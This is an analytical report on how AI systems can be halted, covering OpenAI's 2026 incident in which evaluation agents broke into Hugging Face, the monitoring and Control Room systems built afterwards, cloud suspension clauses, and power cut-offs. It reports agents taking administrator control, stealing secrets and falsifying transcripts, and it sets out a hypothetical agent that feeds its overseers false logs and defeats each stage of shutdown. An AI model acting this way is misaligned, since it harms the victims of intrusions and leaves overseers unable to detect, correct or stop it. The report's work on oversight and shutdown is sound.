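The two accounts' agreement is reassuring, but OpenAI supplied the data for both. The investigators did not check OpenAI's report, and their remit ended on 13 July. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for the 19 July alert, everything after it, and most of what happened before the restart.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ended about six days before the halt, so the halt did not stop it. Perez's figure of four days for OpenAI to trace the intrusion matches the time from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July to the discovery on 20 July, but the discovery came nine days after the first breach on 11 July. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials and closed off its own systems, but it could not switch off an agent on OpenAI's computers. Agents there went back to attacking OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July.

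Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for the first of these, either. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. A large fraction of the runs in two batches, launched at different times, cut off at the same point. If a routine limit inside OpenAI ended them, part of the defence's apparent success was due to scheduling.

According to OpenAI's log, agents first extracted internal information from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation 205 hours later, at 17:37 on 19 July. The alert that led to the halt came after 199 of those hours, so detection took up about 97% of the time to stop. Deciding and acting took the remaining five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. One agent solved its assigned challenge three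 minutes before the first runs stopped.

OpenAI had invested in monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but those monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its August system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour, so the system will look better against this attack than against a new one.

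### The thirty-minute rule and its first test

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's new procedure, which uses layers of monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

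If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule, doubt is enough to pause a run. The rule helps only if the alert ranks as severe, and the same staff might have given a low rank to a network scan during a hacking test.

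OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within thirty minutes of the monitors flagging a concern, so a team could meet both thirty-minute targets and still leave an agent running for an hour.

The procedure failed in an early incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet and asked an outside chatbot questions (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it manually, about two and a half hours after the alert.

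Detection, the slow part in July, took about 12 of the 162 minutes this time. Almost all the delay came after someone at OpenAI had seen a warning. The staff took about two and a half hours, five times as long as the thirty-minute rule allows. The known harm was small, but July's agents needed only about five times that long to become administrators of several Hugging Face clusters. An automatic stop can make things worse if it fails unnoticed, since people may rely on it instead of stopping the model themselves.

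### Control Room

On 9 November, seven weeks after the September failure, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop or pause a job and the end of the model's output. The system connects every research inference workload, including the agents that models run during training and evaluation.

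*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitor or a person marks the job for termination. The next time the job asks for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because of stored copies of earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI wants to remove. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the model refuses all requests that depend on it.

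That last feature is the most valuable because in July the agents took administrator control of part of the research infrastructure, and an agent with that much access might try to disable whatever could stop it. Disabling Control Room should stop the agent along with everything else. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room will also interrupt OpenAI's frontier research.

Control Room could have cut the five and a half hours of 19 July to minutes, but it would not have shortened the 199 hours before the alert. It also doesn't remove what an agent has already set up elsewhere. In July, agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands. Cutting off the model would have stopped new commands from that job but left the program in place, along with the credentials it had helped to collect. Thirty-five seconds is also almost four times as long as the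 coding agent needed to delete PocketOS's database.

The system also depends on monitors recognising trouble. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to alter records of an agent's actions affected the logs its monitors read, so such tampering may not matter. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

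People are still part of the procedure, but OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Monitors can already pause a job themselves. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internet contact is a good trigger for an automatic stop because there is no legitimate reason for an offline job to connect. A vaguer trigger, such as an agent taking an odd route to a permitted goal, would stop far more harmless work.

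Control Room covers research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI relies on separate arrangements for taking down the models that customers use, on the grounds that the public service has a more centralised design. That design may make it technically easier to take a model down, but it does not help anyone decide to do so.

### Halts that developers chose

OpenAI stopped several systems in the summer of 2026 without being ordered to. In July, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff using it saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The model was already doing useful work. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called it a "well loved system" and noted that the pause set back the company's internal progress.

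After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. The first pause stopped agents that were already working, but some of the other measures, such as holding a run that had not started, slowed development without halting anything dangerous.

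On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August until they could be moved to more secure systems. In an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave misalignment as a reason for the wider slowdown and told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees" of it.

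The September escape led to another pause at OpenAI, covering training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company would abandon training the model involved and start a new run. Late that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests.

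Anthropic rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model and froze training environments, but it resisted a general pause. In August it argued that its safeguards were solid enough to make a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, The Next Web reported. Anthropic and OpenAI may have faced different risks at that point, since OpenAI had just had a serious breach.

Most of these halts came before public release, when stopping is easiest. At that stage, the developer runs every copy on machines it controls or rents, and the people who lose access are mostly its own staff. After release, customers depend on the model, and their programs may fail without it. A developer's willingness to interrupt its own research is therefore weak evidence that it would switch off a popular product. The year's most prominent withdrawal of released models, Anthropic's in June, followed a government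 order, though developers sometimes withdraw public products themselves, as Microsoft did with Tay.

The sample is also biased, because a company can publicize stopping a model as proof of its caution, while missed chances to stop one usually stay private. The public knows about the advice of 27 June only because the agents later broke into another company.

### What the safety frameworks cover

The large developers publish frameworks that specify which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold, and the possibility that Astra reached this threshold in August led to the extra monitoring and the paused workloads. So a framework can restrict a model that is already running inside the company. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules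 post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

A capability threshold is a poor trigger for a halt in an emergency like July's. The research model that drove the intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The research model was unusually persistent and had learned bad habits in training, so its behaviour was reason to halt it whatever threshold it had reached. OpenAI is putting its rules for such cases into a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, whose severity levels determine who must respond and how.

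Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not adequately protect a model already in use that had crossed a threshold, it would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release. It allowed the safety case and safeguards to be updated afterward. Neither provision set a deadline for stopping a running model, whereas OpenAI's incident procedure gives its staff thirty minutes.

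## Can a cloud provider cut off an AI customer?

A developer that will not stop its model, or does not know that it should, may still be running it on computers rented from a cloud provider. Standard cloud contracts let the provider cut off a customer immediately, as Google Cloud did when it suspended Railway by mistake. Deliberately cutting off a leading AI developer would be a much bigger decision, since Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay one of its providers about $3 billion a month.

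### Rent, invoices and missed payments

With on-demand use, a customer starts machines as needed, and the provider bills it monthly for the time used. A customer can instead reserve machines for a fixed term, often one or three years, at a lower price paid in advance or in instalments. The largest customers sign contracts lasting several years that commit them to a minimum spend whether or not they use the machines. In an Amazon clause collected in Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples*, the charge for spending less than the minimum is called a "Spend Commitment Shortfall Payment".

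Published terms let cloud providers suspend a customer almost immediately after a missed payment. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend a customer that breaks its payment obligations as soon as AWS gives notice, under its June 2026 customer agreement (AWS, 2026). If the customer still hasn't paid after 30 days of suspension, AWS can end the contract. Google Cloud's April 2026 terms also allowed it to suspend a customer for any late payment, but a bill that the customer disputed in good faith before the due date did not count as late. Google widened this power in September. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google can now suspend a customer that pays in arrears if it reasonably sees a risk of non-payment, even before any payment is late.

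Reserved machines are not exempt under these terms, because a suspension can cover everything in the account. AWS can keep charging during the suspension. Multi-year contracts are harder to describe because Google's published terms do not apply to a customer that has signed its own agreement with the company, as a large AI developer would normally do. The two sides then negotiate the grace period themselves.

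Billing can stop a runaway deployment only if a payment fails. OpenAI was paying to run its agents in July, so even if a monthly invoice had fallen due during the intrusion, billing could have stopped them only if the payment had also failed. Billing offers even less opportunity when a customer has paid for reserved machines in advance, because no further payment is due.

A failed payment is more likely to stop an agent that uses a stolen card. Even so, if the agent opened an account on the first of the month, it could run for weeks before a charge failed, unless the provider became suspicious and billed it early. An agent using a company's stolen keys would be spending that company's money, and AWS holds customers responsible for activity in their accounts whether or not they authorised it. If the company pays for on-demand use, it might discover the intruder from its bill, which grows with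 the activity. Under a fixed commitment, the company could owe the same amount whether or not the agent used its machines.

### What the suspension clauses allow

Cloud providers can suspend customers for reasons other than an unpaid bill. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". It can do the same for a material breach of the agreement, possible fraud or a risk of legal liability. Under its terms, Google normally gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. In more urgent cases, it "may immediately Suspend all or part of Customer's use of the Services".

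| Reason for acting | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Suspension on notice | Suspension, with no stated grace period |
| Forbidden use | Suspension on notice | Suspension after 24 hours, or at once on some grounds |
| Danger to the provider or its customers | Suspension on notice | Immediate suspension |
| Danger to outsiders | Suspension on notice | No separate ground |
| No reason needed | Termination on 30 days' notice | Termination on 30 days' notice |

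The row on outsiders matters most when an agent attacks another company. AWS's clause covers the victim no matter which provider hosts it, while Google's emergency clause protects Google, its customers and their users. If Google had to give the customer running the agent 24 hours before cutting it off, the worst of the attack could be over by then. The agents in July took over several Hugging Face clusters in about 12 hours.

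Google could argue that its terms let it suspend a customer without waiting. A separate list of restrictions forbids violating the acceptable use policy, and breaking a restriction is grounds for immediate suspension. ConductAtlas found that Google extended the restrictions in October to name AI agents explicitly, which makes the argument easier when a customer's agent is causing the trouble.

These clauses give the provider a standing opportunity to halt a deployment, and on paper it is about as fast as any could be. The provider has a right to act but no duty to. AWS's agreement also excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months, so a mistaken suspension would probably cost AWS more in lost business than in damages.

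Knowing when to cut off a customer is harder. AWS agrees not to look at customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when investigating a possible violation, and it uses automated tools to detect abuse of its own generative AI services. Those tools presumably wouldn't cover a customer that runs its own model on rented machines. An agent breaking into a competitor's servers may look to the provider like any other busy program until the victim complains.

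### Nine minutes at Railway

Google's suspension of Railway shows how fast a cloud provider can cut off a customer when no person has to decide. On 19 May 2026, an automated action affected many accounts at once, and Google warned none of the customers beforehand. Khanduri and De Arkland say Google suspended Railway's account at 22:20 UTC. Railway filed an urgent ticket two minutes later, and Google restored the account at 22:29.

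Railway's account was back after nine minutes, but its machines were still off and its disks inaccessible. All the disks were ready by 23:54, traffic resumed at 01:38, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway has over three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). A provider that suspended an AI company on a false alarm could reverse its decision in minutes and still leave the company's customers without a service for hours.

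The halt was also less complete than it looked, because Railway's machines at Amazon and in its own data centres kept running. Users lost access to them only because Railway's network relied on Google's servers to find them. An AI agent on those machines might have gone on sending emails and calling other companies' services, since an agent may not need users to reach it.

InfoQ (2026) noted that Google did not explain the suspension publicly. At least one Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure cloud within about a day. Railway plans to keep Google only as a backup for the systems that carry its customers' traffic. That is sensible engineering, and it means that another suspension by Google, justified or not, would stop less of Railway's service.

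### Deliberate cut-offs

Platforms and cloud providers account for 34 of the 241 halts in Perez's incident record, so providers do sometimes act on purpose. In the best-known removal of a cloud customer, which did not involve AI, Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that it had failed to control posts inciting violence. Amazon gave notice on 9 January and ended service late the following night. Parler sued but failed to win an order restoring its account. It came back online on 15 February, after about five weeks, with a much smaller host, SkySilk.

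Microsoft acted more slowly and cut off less. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September, 50 days after the report, it disabled the unit's access to some storage and AI services. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

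Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content during the review. It relied on news reports and its own business records, which may be all a provider has when its contract promises privacy. The delay gave the customer time to leave. Parler got barely a day's notice and was offline for five weeks, although other companies' reluctance to host it must explain much of that time.

None of these customers was a frontier AI developer. How long a customer takes to move to another provider depends heavily on the size of its operation. A program that calls a model over the internet needs one modest server, available to rent elsewhere within minutes. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of specialised processors cannot replace them in a week, because very few places have that many to spare. In principle, a cut-off is therefore most effective against the largest customers.

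### Landlords who are also investors and rivals

Some frontier developers have no outside cloud provider that could cut them off. Google runs its models largely in its own data centres, and SpaceX owns both the developer xAI and the Colossus data centres in Memphis. When the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, that company has another way to shut down a model, but no outside provider can decide to do so.

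Anthropic rents computing power from several companies, so no single provider could be sure of halting Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, put Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more over ten years, spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If one of them cut Anthropic off, the company could send some requests to machines elsewhere and turn other users away. It may have little spare capacity, though. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that demand had grown at an annual rate of 80 times, when the company had planned for 10.

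Cloud providers have mixed motives for cutting off an AI customer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also build models that compete with Claude, so cutting Anthropic off would hurt their investment but help their own products. Nvidia sold the chips and also financed cloud companies that rent them out, until it paused such deals in August over concerns about control and competition (The American Bazaar, *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns*, 2026). Google also rents computing from SpaceX. According to SpaceX's filings, it pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026). A provider that does not want to act alone can report a problem instead, as Amazon did when it warned the US government about Anthropic's Fable 5.

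AI contracts are large enough to make any provider hesitate to cut off a customer. Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer. Its first contracts with SpaceX, in May 2026, were worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By November the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion through 2029. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which was expected in December.

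At that rate, a day of computing costs about $100 million, and a pause as short as OpenAI's thirty-minute window for false alarms costs about $2 million. SpaceX could afford to lose that much, and might not lose even that if its contract resembles AWS's published terms, because Anthropic would still owe the rent. But SpaceX could not easily replace the $37 billion a year it would lose if Anthropic stopped trusting it and left. The money is therefore a strong reason to avoid a permanent cut-off and a weaker reason to avoid a pause, as long as the pause is short. Railway's eight hours suggest that a pause may not stay short.

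### The right to take the computers back

When SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company had the right to take back its computers if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". The lease covered the whole data centre, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

Fortune (2026) described this as a kill-switch clause, but the press release did not include the condition, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counts as harming humanity, and so saw the post as a new supply risk for Anthropic. Because Musk's company sells a competing model, Grok, Anthropic would have good reason to be suspicious of any use of the clause. A sensible customer would respond by making sure it could operate without the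 provider.

The termination right in the companies' filings takes months to use. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice during an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that this period had grown. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, notice was possible from about August 2026. Under the amended agreements Anthropic filed in October, notice is possible from January 2027 for one agreement and from March for the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. In early December 2026, the ordinary termination clause therefore could not free any processors for about four months.

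SpaceX wanted an exit for commercial reasons. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's filing had not mentioned the six months, as The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* observed, so investors could not have known from it when SpaceX was free to leave. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in 2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) noted that SpaceX could use it for Grok or rent it to someone else. Moving the machines from one AI system to another might end a particular danger, but it would not reduce the amount of AI in operation.

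Negotiated contracts may well contain an emergency suspension clause like AWS's, which would be far more useful than a 90-day exit. But a provider that rents out an entire data centre may see little more than power use and network traffic. If one agent running there goes wrong, the provider might have to either ask Anthropic to find it or shut off every user whose requests run in that data centre.

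### Finding the account

A rogue agent that has left its developer's systems needs a computer to run on, and renting a server is one of the easier ways to get one. Under its agreement, AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment. Stricter identity checks, like those banks run on new customers, might keep an agent from opening an account, or at least give investigators a name to start from.

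Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, recommend that cloud providers, online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers use such checks or require proof that the customer is human. They see either measure as a way to slow an agent's spread. They are less hopeful about locating an agent that has already spread. In a good case, investigators might trace its internet address to a few data centres, but copies on home computers or hijacked machines could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" to find.

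The US government proposed a version of these checks on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the proposal would require US cloud providers to run identification programmes for their customers and report when foreign customers used their machines to train large AI models. It would also let the Commerce Department restrict dealings with foreign people or places involved in malicious cyber activity. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. According to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, the final version was still pending in about spring 2026 and would give providers a year to comply. Even if the department had published it in December 2026, providers would have had until December 2027 to comply.

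The proposal would be poorly suited to runaway agents in any case. It was meant to identify foreign hackers and foreign developers of large models, and an agent that escaped from an American company could pose as an American customer. An agent could also pay a person to open the account, or steal the credentials of a customer who had passed every check. July's agents needed no false identity while they worked on OpenAI's own computers, since any company renting those computers to OpenAI would have known that OpenAI was its customer.

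Monitoring an account's behavior may reveal things that identity documents don't. In September 2026, a wave of bans hit customers who used Claude through AWS and Microsoft in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. According to 雷峰网's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, one account registered in Singapore was identified by its activity on a Sunday that was a working day in mainland China, to compensate for the Mid-Autumn holiday. This method depends on human working hours, which an AI agent doesn't keep. A provider would have to look for other signs, such as machines that start more machines through the night, but many legitimate customers do that too.

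## Would cutting the electricity work?

If a cloud provider cannot find the agent's account or will not suspend it, officials could try to have the data centre's electricity cut. But the utility controls only one of the data centre's sources of power, and US law gives officials no quick way to make the utility cut that supply.

### How a data centre gets its power

A large data centre usually draws power from the high-voltage network through its own substation. Its connection agreement with the utility sets how much it may draw and what equipment it must install, and normally lasts as long as the utility serves the site. The separate supply contracts are long because utilities want to recover the cost of new lines and power stations. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.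 Microsoft's 2024 contract for the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island runs for 20 years.

A 12-year electricity contract has about a 0.1% chance of coming up for renewal during a 4.5-day incident, and a 2% chance during one that lasts 90 days. For a 20-year contract, the chances are about 0.06% and 1.2%. Even if the contract expired during the incident, the servers would probably stay on. When a contract lapses, the utility usually moves the customer to a standard rate. A contract like Microsoft's determines who pays for a power station's output, but the electricity comes from the shared grid.

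Backup equipment at the site keeps the servers running when grid power fails. *Incident Review*, from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply immediately switches the servers to batteries, which can carry the load only briefly, but long enough to start a generator. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose momentum generates power while a diesel engine starts. Sites commonly store enough diesel for a day or two at full load and arrange deliveries for longer outages.

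A growing number of data center developers want their own power stations as the main supply. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas with no grid connection, and a similar one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with Chevron 30 miles away. A utility could not cut the power to either site.

Officials may not know what generators a site has. New Jersey fined a data centre that powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant $1 million after a drone revealed 62 gas generators the site had secretly installed, according to Hale (2026), *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*.

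### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. At least three times since 2024, disturbances on the grid that serves them have shown how well their backup power works.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls kept trying to restore it, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) moved to backup power. About 1,260 MW of that stayed off the grid for hours, mainly because many sites switch to backup after three voltage dips in a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand.

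At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled loose. This time about 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid, nearly 4% of all demand on the system run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic. They disconnected in two waves, because the sudden loss of the first group raised the voltage and caused the second to disconnect. PJM called it the largest event of its kind in its history. A similar event on 17 February 2025, in the same part of PJM's network, had disconnected about 1,500 MW. In the July 2026 event, the data centres returned within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings presented with Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

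In July 2024 and July 2026, the sites' own controls, not the utility, disconnected them from the grid. These events therefore show that backup power takes over quickly, even when thousands of megawatts are needed at once, but not how long it lasts. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 is better evidence on that. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environment agency, reports that data centres dependent on the substation ran on backup power for several days.

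Grid regulators want data centres to disconnect less readily. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit the first binding reliability standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Rules on staying connected through a voltage dip should follow in 2027. These rules will make the grid more stable, but they won't help anyone shut a site down.

### The Brown University paper

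*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power.

They put power last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
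|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
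| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The scenario is deliberately less than apocalyptic, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a grave enough emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier developer's closed model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer cannot shut it down.

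Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of which ones to revoke. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

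Colgan and colleagues argue that so many safeguards could fail together without implausibly bad luck, because a capable system would try to cause all of the failures. It could deceive or coerce the people who might order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. This is a good argument, but it also makes the scenario less plausible, because the agent has to be capable enough to defeat everyone on the lower rungs, yet unable to set itself up elsewhere before the power goes off. An agent that can create credentials on a verified account could probably use one of them to rent another server. Colgan and colleagues accept in a footnote that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

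That leaves a middle range of cases, in which the agent is dangerous, officials know where its hardware is and it cannot easily move. Even then, Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. A running model is harder to locate than one in training because it needs far less computing power, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

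The legal trouble is that grid rules assume the danger is electrical and local. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a facility whose software is hurting people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself by then.

Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route when companies will not act voluntarily, and call a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop". A court order could force an unwilling data-centre operator to act at rung 4 of the ladder, turning off the leased machines while leaving its other tenants running, whereas the utility can only cut off the whole building, and the backup generators would then start.

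### Who can order a disconnection

Hogan Lovells' *State legislative and regulatory initiatives to address concerns* notes that states have the main role in regulating how power reaches US customers. Several bodies can still interrupt a site's supply, each on its own grounds.

| Who | Usual grounds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Unpaid bills, after notice; a dangerous electrical condition; an instruction from the grid operator | The site loses grid power |
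| Grid operator | A shortage or instability on the network | The utility reduces or cuts supply |
| State utility commission | A breach of the state's rules on electricity service, usually after a hearing | The utility changes or ends the service |
| US Energy Department | War or an electricity emergency | In 2026, permission to move data centres onto their own generators |

None of these grounds fits the Brown scenario well. A utility can often disconnect a customer without notice if the customer's wiring might electrocute someone or damage the network. But a data centre with a runaway agent inside poses no electrical hazard and pays its bills. A utility that cut it off would risk lawsuits from the operator and all the tenants.

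The Energy Department's main emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It covers sudden surges in demand, shortages of electricity and "other causes", which sounds broad enough to include a rogue AI. But it lets the department require temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, so using it to stop delivery to one customer would stretch the wording. The customer could also challenge the order in court.

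The department has begun to use the section on data centres, though only to relieve the grid. Between May and July 2026 it issued six authorisations to PJM and to Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana. These let the operators push data centres onto their own backup generators, according to *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026). In early July PJM warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but by late July neither operator had required anyone to do so. The measure leaves the servers running on diesel, so it would not stop an AI deployment, though 15 minutes would be very fast for a halt.

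Another section of the act, added in 2015, lets the energy secretary order emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. A cyberattack that threatens the systems running the grid can qualify as one. The section might cover an agent that attacks power stations, and perhaps the agent in the Brown scenario, because its victims include utilities. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that extorted money only from hospitals.

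Even rules for power shortages meet resistance. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages, Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

### Texas builds a switch for shortages

Under Senate Bill 6, Texas already requires much of the equipment that an emergency cut-off would need. The law took effect when the governor signed it in June 2025, according to *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers* (Tsveklova and Jamison, 2025). It applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state.

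The compulsory part covers non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, so data centres that connected earlier are exempt. The covered sites must accept cuts during "firm load shed", when demand exceeds supply and the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers who normally have uninterrupted service. Pillsbury notes that utilities must have procedures for cutting off the covered sites and install any equipment needed. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6* (2025) describes the result as remote disconnection.

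Under a voluntary scheme, customers that use at least 75 MW can agree to reduce demand or switch to backup generation when asked, Utility Dive reports. The scheme requires at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. That much notice is reasonable for a heatwave, which forecasters can predict, but far too long for an agent that is breaking into hospitals.

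The law also regulates data centres built beside existing power stations. The state's utility commission can attach conditions to these arrangements, including a duty to reduce load, and must review any open-ended conditions at least every five years. Such a review would very rarely fall during an emergency. If the commission does not rule on a proposed arrangement in time, the arrangement is approved by default.

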